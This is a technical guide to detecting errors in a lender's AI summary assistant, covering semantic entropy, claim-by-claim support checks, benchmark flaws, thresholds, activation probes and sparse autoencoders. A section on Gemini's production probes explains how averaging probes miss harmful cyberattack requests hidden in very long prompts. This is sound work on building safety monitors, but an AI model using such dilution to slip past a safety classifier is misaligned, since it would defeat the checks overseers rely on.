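Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because models given them made too few mistakes to study. The result therefore applies to answers from memory, and a lender can't assume the method will perform as well on summaries of documents.

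For longer texts, they split a biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy across those answers and the original claim. In a test with 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

The method can group answers incorrectly. In one example, some answers gave the date of a satellite television launch as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the difference did not matter. The lender would have to decide in advance whether "about a year" and "14 months" mean the same thing.

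Sampling ten extra answers for each of 10,000 files also costs about $1,100 at the price used earlier, or $6,100 if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer.

### Errors that every answer repeats

Any method that relies on disagreement between answers will miss mistakes the model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stay as common, and sometimes become more common, as models get larger. All four kinds of detector it tested, including some that don't rely on agreement, had clear difficulty with these errors.

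Rewording the question can uncover some wrong answers. Kim and colleagues took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in other words, with varied instructions and settings. With ten paraphrases per question, the models answered 62% of the questions correctly in at least one version and 36% wrongly in every version. For the other 2%, they expressed uncertainty.

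They then added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The share of confident errors that persisted across every version fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with an admission of uncertainty rose to 32%. Adding this instruction costs little, so the lender should try it before buying a detector. But seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. The detectors' average scores were highest for questions on which the model would admit uncertainty if allowed to, which are the questions where a reader least needs a detector.

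### Checking each claim against the documents

Groundedness requires a comparison with the source. The tester, or more often a program, splits the answer into claims that can each be right or wrong, finds the relevant passages, and tests each claim against them:

| Claim in the summary | Where the support is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She was out of work for 14 months | Employment record and letter | Supported |
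| The gap followed a factory closure | Nowhere | Unsupported |
| Her debt-to-income ratio is 46% | $2,300 of payments in the credit report, $5,000 of income in the income statement | Supported, after a calculation |
| The limit is 43% | Policy excerpt | Supported |

The third claim shows why the choice of passages matters. Neither document contains the ratio, so a program that compares the claim with one document at a time would find no support for it.

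An entailment model can do the comparison by scoring whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *SelfCheckGPT* leaves out the "neither" score and calculates probabilities from the other two, which is unsafe when checking whether documents support a claim. Suppose the raw scores for the factory claim are 0.5 for entailment, −0.5 for contradiction and 3.0 for neither. Without the "neither" score, the probability of contradiction is 27% and the claim seems acceptable. With all three scores, the probability of entailment is 7%, which correctly shows that the documents don't support the claim.

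A source text can make these checks considerably better. When Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's sentences with the opening paragraph of the real article instead of with 20 samples, the score on their harder task rose from 53 to 65, and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

Other detectors learn from answers that people have labelled. Many developers use RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama wrote from supplied documents. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), it covers question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Its labels distinguish contradictions from baseless additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones. In the lender's summary, a gap of 12 months would count as a contradiction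 and the factory as a baseless addition. A detector trained on news and business listings may do badly on credit reports.

A company can also ask a second language model to judge each claim. This takes little work to set up and handles calculations and paraphrase better than word matching does. However, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found low agreement between several automatic judges when it used them to measure how many unsupported statements remained after repair. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) asked four open models directly whether answers were grounded. The AUROC was at least 0.166 lower than with a probe trained on the same models' activations, a method the next section explains.

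Amazon, Google and Microsoft have sold support checks as cloud services. The customer sends the answer with the source text and receives a score or a list of unsupported passages. This saves development work, but the lender still has to supply the right documents, choose a threshold and test the results on its own files.

Any of these checks will wrongly flag long answers more often than short ones if the lender flags every answer with at least one claim marked unsupported. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims will wrongly flag about 18% of sound answers that contain ten claims.

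### What recent benchmarks show

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, mathematics, code and answers based on documents. Which detector worked best depended on the task and the model. Access to activations raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve results. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), adding activations to combined output-based signals raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another.

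Some older benchmarks make detection look easier than it is. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put the text of both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a crude word-overlap measure that used no model had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector with a similar score may only have learned how the false answers were worded.

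On RAGTruth, which doesn't have this flaw, all 22 methods, including *SelfCheckGPT* and semantic entropy, scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was reliably better than guessing. Most of them look for signs of uncertainty inside or outside the model and don't check claims against the documents, so the result doesn't show that such checks fail. RAGTruth's human labels also apply to answers from particular older models, and another model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to errors in those answers. On another dataset, HaluBench, the best two methods scored about 0.91, but both were probes trained on labelled examples. The methods that needed no labels stayed near 0.5.

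Loose scoring of correctness inflated other results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined studies that counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the fraction of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference, and $R$ is the fraction of words in the reference that also appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "14 months". The correct answer "The applicant was out of work for 14 months between the two jobs" scores 0.27, so it counts as a hallucination, while the wrong answer "12 months" scores 0.50 and counts as correct.

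Long answers therefore tend to count as wrong, and a detector whose score rises with length will seem to find errors. The researchers relabelled the answers using a language model as judge, which agreed with people much better than ROUGE-L did. For Mistral 7B on one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities then fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and its average score hardly changed with Llama 3.1 8B.

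Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the better labels, so length remained a useful signal. The table gives the average AUROC over three sets of questions, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

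A company testing a detector should compare it with a baseline that uses only answer length. If an expensive detector is barely more accurate than a word count, it may not be worth the cost.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, *OpenHalDet* leaves refusals out, and Kim and colleagues report them separately. A detector that is good at recognising "I don't know" would look best in *The Illusion of Progress*. All of these studies tested open models, so a lender cannot tell directly from their results how well a detector will work on a current closed model.

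### Thresholds and base rates

A detector produces a score, and the lender has to decide how high it must be before somebody reviews the answer. Suppose 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
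| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags are right, or 30%. With $\pi$ for the share of wrong answers, $t$ for the share of errors caught and $f$ for the share of correct answers flagged, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 20% of answers contained errors, 67% of the same detector's flags would be correct. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 5% to 20% for systems that answer specialised questions from retrieved documents, so this range is realistic.

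A detector's published precision can mislead a company whose model hallucinates less often than the one tested. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a test in which 80.8% of the flagged answers contained hallucinations. But 34.9% of all the answers in the test contained them, far more than a lender would tolerate. If only 5% of answers contained hallucinations, and the detector caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, about 29% of its flags would be correct. In the test, the detector also missed 203 answers that people had labelled as hallucinated.

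The detector in the 10,000-answer example is better than most of those in the benchmarks. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector's AUROC is about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a detector with semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.79 would catch only about 220 of the 500 errors with the same 950 false alarms.

Even so, a detector whose flags are mostly false may be worth having. If a review costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $200, the lender should review any answer with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. In the example, 1,350 reviews would cost $6,750 and prevent losses of $80,000 if the officers find the error each time. But they may stop looking closely after seeing that seven flags in ten are false.

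To choose the threshold, the lender needs its own labelled answers, including wrong ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for an idealised setting, that reliable detection is possible if the detector learns from labelled errors as well as correct examples. With correct examples alone, detection is as hard as a problem long known to be largely intractable. At a 5% error rate, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 50 errors, so an estimate that the detector catches 80% of them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%.

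### What a flag explains

High semantic entropy shows that the model's answer is unstable. A failed support check shows that the documents don't back a claim, and usually identifies which one. The loan officer can then strike out the mention of the factory or ask the applicant about it. Neither result shows why the model wrote the claim. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that most detection methods verify outputs and don't diagnose the internal mechanisms responsible.

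A flagged claim may also have had no effect on the decision. The assistant might have referred the file just as often if it had never mentioned a factory.

Passing the check is no evidence that an explanation is faithful, either. When the assistant gave the debt-to-income ratio as its reason for REFER, the explanation would have passed every check in this section because the documents support both the ratio and the limit, yet lowering the ratio had little effect on the decision. Documents can support the facts in an explanation, but they contain no evidence that those facts caused the model's decision.

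### Checking retrieval, prompt and model in turn

The tester can narrow down the cause of a flagged claim by changing one part of the system at a time. She first submits the unchanged file 100 times and finds that 58 of the summaries mention a factory closure.

She starts with retrieval, the step that selects the documents and puts their text into the prompt. She compares the exact text the assistant received with the lender's records, because a search may have missed a document or a file converter may have dropped a page. If a document supports the false claim, the error is in the document, and changing the model won't help. Here nothing is missing, but no document says why the job ended. When she adds a sentence to the letter saying that the applicant left to care for her father, none of the 100 summaries mentions the factory, so the assistant invents a reason only when the file doesn't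 give one.

Next she examines the lender's prompt, which includes the instruction "state the reason for any gap in employment", although the documents don't give a reason. She adds "or write 'not stated'", removes the sentence about the father and runs the file again. The factory now appears in 4 of 100 summaries, a fall of 54 points. That is far beyond the noise floor, so the instruction contributed to the error.

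Both changes worked, so the missing fact (a retrieval problem) and the demand for a reason (a prompt problem) produced the error together, and the lender can fix whichever is easier. Rewording the instruction takes less work than collecting more documents about every applicant, but researchers often don't test whether it would be enough. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues examined, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and 11% did so without checking whether other wording or settings would remove the error.

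If neither change had helped, she would test the model. She would try about ten paraphrases of the instructions, the number at which Kim and colleagues found their labels became fairly stable, and then send the same prompt to a different model. An error that survives every paraphrase but disappears with the second model suggests a problem with the first model. An error that both models make may still come from the shared prompt or from similar training data. Another paraphrase might also have worked, so she could conclude only that the model failed under the conditions she tried.

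Fraunhofer IKS recommends better source data or retrieval for mistakes about supplied information, and better reasoning, calibration and internal checks for mistakes that arise in the model. The tester's results are enough to choose between these remedies, but not to explain what happened inside the model when it produced the word "factory".

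## Detecting errors with probes on activations

The tester found a cause for the false claim about a factory, but other summaries will contain other errors, and checks on the text will miss some of them. If the lender moves the summaries to an open model on its own machines, the tester can also look for signs of error in the activations. The tester can save the activations from each summary and train a probe on them to estimate the probability that the summary contains an error.

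### Building a probe

The work has six steps:

1. Collect summaries and have people label each one as sound or wrong.
2. Choose a layer of the model and the tokens at which to read it.
3. Pool the activations at those tokens, usually by averaging them, into one list of numbers $h$ per summary.
4. Fit a weight for each number in the list.
5. Choose a threshold, using summaries that played no part in the fitting.
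6. Test the probe on summaries of a different kind, such as those from another branch or loan product.

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability of an error. If $h$ had only three numbers, (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), with weights (0.9, −1.1, 0.4) and a constant of −1.1, the sum would be 0.85 and the probability 0.70. With $y_i = 1$ for a wrong summary and 0 for a sound one, the software chooses the weights that minimise

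$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which matters because a real $h$ has thousands of numbers and the probe can easily memorise its training examples. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this with probes trained on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from supplied documents. With all 5,120 numbers from their largest model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers and about 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each $h$ to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894. A stronger penalty on the weights worked about as well.

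They also tested which tokens and layer to use. Averaging activations over the whole answer scored at least 0.07 higher than using any single token. The best layer was just past the middle of the model, and using the last layer instead lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08. Other researchers have found the best layer closer to the end, so the tester should try several and choose among them using only training data. She should also keep all summaries of the same applicant in either the training data or the test data, or the probe may score well by identifying the applicant rather than detecting errors.

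A threshold set on someone else's data can perform badly. In the same study, the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 0.76 at a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. AUROC also fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the researchers accidentally ran the model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

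Probes fail the sixth step most often. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, although the same kinds of probe usually scored above 0.7 on datasets they had been trained on. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to HaluEval without retraining, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summarisation. The question-answering scores may overstate how well the probes work, because some of HaluEval's false answers are easy to recognise by their wording.

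### From false statements to invented names

Azaria and Mitchell published an influential early probe, SAPLMA, in 2023. They gave a model true and false statements and trained a small neural network on the model's activations to distinguish the two. Later papers often use SAPLMA as a baseline but don't always describe it the same way. Li and colleagues, in their study of what activations add to output signals, describe it as a network with three hidden layers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as a logistic regression.

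In 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of whether an answer is true. The developer samples repeated answers and calculates their entropy while collecting training data. The trained probe then estimates the entropy from a single answer, which avoids most of the computation that sampling requires. Nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. The estimates detect errors somewhat less well than sampling does and, like semantic entropy itself, can't be expected to reveal errors that the model repeats every time.

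Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that the signs of an error are concentrated at a few informative tokens. They also tested whether probes trained on one dataset work on another. According to Li and colleagues, the probes had only a limited advantage over a baseline that used the model's output logits.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) moved from scoring whole answers to scoring individual tokens. Their probe scores each token as the model writes it, so software can flag an invented name, date or citation before the answer is finished. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

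Training such a probe requires labels for individual tokens. Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. They counted entities with too little evidence as hallucinated. Each label covers a whole entity, but often only part of the entity is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The probe learns from every token early in training, but later it therefore learns only from the highest-scoring token in each labelled span. This trains it to give at least one token a high score if the span is false and every token a low score if it is true.

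With Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long texts. Adding small trainable adapters to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The adapters can change what the model writes, so their training included a penalty to limit this. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones.

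These figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, some of which are wrong. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test on Wikipedia text with 904 planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The method can also miss claims that the loan file doesn't support, because it looks for entities that are false in the world. A loan summary can contain a real company and a correct date that appear nowhere in the file. To detect such claims, the lender needs training labels made by comparing each summary with its documents.

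Recent methods have raised scores on familiar data more than on new data. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few artificial tokens into the text and train them together with the probe, leaving the model's own weights fixed. This method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-32B on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The method also did better in eight of nine combinations when predicting errors before the model had written its answer. But on datasets left out of training, its advantage was clear only for trivia. Training took 27 hours for the slowest combination, whereas fitting a linear probe to saved activations is quick.

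Results on RAGTruth conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found every method near chance, including two supervised probes, but the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.88 to 0.89. Both teams tested answers that other models had written, so the source of the answers can't explain the gap, but the amount of training data may. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers and set a fifth aside for testing, which left about 400 to train a probe with 49,164 inputs per answer. A failed trial with a few hundred summaries therefore wouldn't show the lender that probes won't work.

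### What activations add to the output

A lender that can read activations can also check the text and the token probabilities, and sample more answers. A probe is worth building only if it catches errors that these checks miss. Li and colleagues tested whether probes do this in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiments used two computer security tasks. In the open recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. In the multiple-choice task, the model chose one of four options. Qwen made errors in 8% of 8,664 recall answers and 18% of 1,750 multiple-choice answers.

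The researchers first built the best detector they could without activations, from five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifier or the chosen letter
- its form, such as its length and layout
- its text
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers
- the prompt

They trained a classifier on each block and another to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from a linear probe on a layer 70% of the way through the model, and measured the gain:

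$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{outputs} + \text{activations}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{outputs})$$

| Task and model | Outputs | Activations | Both | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
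| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |

On open recall, activations added almost nothing for Qwen. The probe's AUROC of 0.94 would look impressive if reported by itself, but the identifier alone gave 0.9826. The same identifiers appeared in both training and test data, so a classifier could have memorised which ones were invented. Li and colleagues tried to split the data so that no identifier appeared in both sets, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the answers into one group. The result therefore doesn't show how well any of these detectors would recognise an identifier they had never seen.

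Activations helped more on multiple-choice questions. Part of Llama's gain arose because the baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation Llama wrote with it. When the researchers added the full response to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, so its gain hardly changed.

A weak baseline can increase the gain from activations even when the combined detector is worse. Without token probabilities and repeated answers, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain from activations rose to 0.257. But the combined detector scored 0.825, down from 0.849 with those signals included. A company that is offered a probe therefore needs the combined score as well as the gain to judge it.

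In the earlier example, the lender has 10,000 summaries, 500 of them wrong, and a 10% false alarm rate. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, Qwen's gain of 0.0289 means the combined detector would catch about 285 errors, compared with about 250 for the output-based one. At $200 per uncaught error, that would save about $7,000, which may or may not cover the cost of labelling and engineering. The study covers only two small models and one subject. Its baseline also left out semantic entropy, and including it might have reduced the gain further.

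### Reading a closed model's answers with an open one

A lender that stays with a rented model can run the documents and the finished summary through an open observer model, then train a probe on the observer's activations. Rathmayr and colleagues obtained their RAGTruth results this way. The observer processes the text once without generating any, and this took about 60 milliseconds per answer with a model of 3 billion weights. Moving to 14 billion weights raised AUROC only from 0.879 to 0.894. Averaging the larger observer's score with the score from a detector trained to mark unsupported passages in the text gave an AUROC of 0.924.

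The pooled scores somewhat overstate how well the probes detect unsupported answers. RAGTruth contains answers from six models, whose rates of unsupported answers range from 9% to 56%. A probe can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to all of the worst model's answers, even if it can't tell which of them are unsupported. When AUROC was measured separately for each model, the average with the larger observer was 0.857. For GPT-4, the model most like the one a lender might rent, AUROC was 0.811, based on only 42 unsupported answers.

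Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered performance by at most about 0.02, which is good evidence that a probe can work on a model it was not trained on. However, all six models date from 2023. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned the conventions of that dataset's annotators. The data are in English, and the researchers make no claim about finance.

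In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the token at which a hallucination begins. They compared the activations of the model writing the text with those of an observer, a second model reading the same text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0.005. With the best classifier for each, a small observer, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights, scored 0.242 on answers from the larger Mistral 7B, while Mistral's own activations scored 0.221. The difference could easily be chance, because the test contained only 57 tokens where a hallucination began, again from RAGTruth, and the researchers trained each classifier once. Mistral's own activations scored higher with two simpler classifiers. The researchers also selected the layers they thought most informative, but in a later check on another model, randomly chosen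 layers did about as well.

Mrykhin and Malykh found that probes usually worked best on answers from the model whose activations they read. But when they compared probes on the same answers, the probe on the largest model usually did best, even if another model had written the answers. They tested this only on trivia questions. A lender without access to its model's activations may therefore be able to use a probe on another large model, but it would have to test this on its own summaries.

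### Probes in Gemini

The best-documented use of probes in a large commercial service is to detect harmful requests rather than errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Building a probe to detect errors would involve much the same engineering problems.

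The main problem was prompt length. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but some users submit whole code repositories of several hundred thousand tokens. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in such a prompt because the harmless tokens dominate the average. Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts with an average above 0. It flags the request in a 100-token prompt, where the average is 0.2, but misses it in a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is about −0.9999.

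The table shows how often several detectors made mistakes. None of the probes had seen long prompts in training.

| Detector | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
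| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Using only the highest-scoring tokens solved one problem but created another, because a long text has many tokens and any of them could score as harmful. Averaging scores over short windows was a better compromise. The lender could run into the same failure if it trained a probe on summaries of a few sentences and then used it on long reports with one false claim.

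Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to the more expensive language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to say that the cascade matched Flash. The saving is clear, because the probe reads activations that the service has already computed.

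This comparison uses a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed harmful request, because harmful requests are rare and the company doesn't want to block ordinary users. A lender would choose different weights, since a missed error may cost it far more than an unnecessary review. If the lender's probe sent 8% of 10,000 summaries to a language model for checking, the lender would pay for 800 checks instead of 10,000.

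### Training with few known errors

A lender whose model is right 95% of the time will collect correct summaries much faster than wrong ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether extra examples of the more common class improve a probe. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with between one and ten positive examples. One version used the same number of negative examples, and the other used all that were available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

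Using all the negative examples raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. For the linear probes, the researchers weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts 350 times as much. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 or more positive examples. So a lender with ten confirmed errors should keep all its sound summaries in the training data.

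The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam. Doubling the number of examples with this generated text helped about as much as doubling it with real examples, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and neither task involved unsupported claims. Claims can be false in more ways than ten examples can show, so the lender should treat a probe trained on so few as a way to find more errors for people to label.

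### Why a successful probe is not an explanation

A probe can show that information is recoverable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. When the assistant writes that the applicant's ratio is "46%, above the limit of 43%", its activations very probably encode that she is over the limit, and a probe could learn to detect this. Yet lowering the ratio hardly changed how often the assistant answered REFER. An auditor who took the probe's success as evidence that the ratio drove the decision would give the applicant the wrong reason.

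The probe may also have learned something other than the error. Suppose most of the wrong summaries came from files with badly scanned letters. Activations differ between scanned and typed text, so a probe could score well by recognising scans, but it would fail if the lender bought a better scanner. Li and colleagues' identifiers show how strong such a cue can be. Answer length is another cue, and on RAGTruth it had an AUROC of 0.66 on its own. Rathmayr and colleagues checked for this by comparing only answers of similar length. Their probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so it was not relying mainly on length.

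Such a cue is hard to see in thousands of unlabelled weights. Rakuten and Barclays have instead trained probes on labelled features, which the next section explains.

### Control tasks and what they leave open

A probe with enough capacity can do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They worked with probes that predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can only learn them word by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

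$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

The tester could give every employer in her files a random label and train the same probe to predict that label from new summaries that mention those employers. If the probe reached 80% on real errors and 76% on the random labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two, would be only 4 points, and she should suspect that it had memorised names. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

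Researchers have adapted the idea to rule out particular cues. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising where a state came from. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. The lender's tester could shuffle labels separately among scanned and typed files. If her probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would have learned to recognise scans.

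She can do this only for cues she has thought of. High selectivity does not rule out the others, because random labels test for memorising, not for a cue that goes along with errors in the data. For example, a probe that recognised scans would fail on random employer labels and so have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in stating that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the property in question.

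Low selectivity is ambiguous too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74% accuracy on the random labels, about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that activations hold no information about random labels, since activations identify the word and a probe can use that to look up the label.

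Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, the tester has to change the activations and see whether the summary changes.

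## Breaking activations down into named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help the tester see whether her probe reacts to errors or to badly scanned letters. It is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature usually has a label, such as "breaks in employment".

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers often call each position in a layer's list of activations a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so an analyst can't simply read one neuron as gaps in employment and another as debt. In their 2025 study of language models in finance, Tatsat and Shater attribute this to superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

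Suppose a layer had only two neurons and had to represent three concepts. It could use these patterns:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in employment | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| High debt | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Missing document | −0.50 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.50 on neuron 1 could mean high debt or a missing document, so that neuron can't be interpreted alone. The two neurons' values together identify the concept if only one concept is present. If the file contains both a gap and high debt, their patterns add up to (0.50, 0.87), which matches none of the three individual patterns. Superposition therefore works best when few of the possible concepts occur at once, as in most text. A loan file, for example, rarely mentions cooking or football.

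### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one token. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights and adds constants, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The result, $h$, has one number for each feature and is much longer than $x$. The decoder approximates $x$ by adding the features' patterns, each multiplied by its number in $h$. These patterns are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and together form the dictionary.

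In the two-neuron example, the encoder could use the three patterns in the table as its weights, with no constants. For an activation of (−0.50, 0.87), it would calculate −0.5, 1.0 and −0.5. ReLU would change these to 0, 1 and 0, so only "high debt" would be active, and the decoder would return the original activation.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

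The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature values multiplied by $\alpha$. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of weakly active features, too many for anyone to interpret. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the high-debt activation has a loss of 0.10, all of it from the penalty. When the gap and high debt occur together, the encoder gives each a value of 0.5 instead of 1, and the loss rises to 0.35 because the reconstruction is worse.

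Many newer SAEs don't use this penalty and instead keep only the largest values, for example the top 64 at each token. Training an SAE doesn't change the language model's own weights.

### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a developer usually collects the passages that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. A second model can check the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

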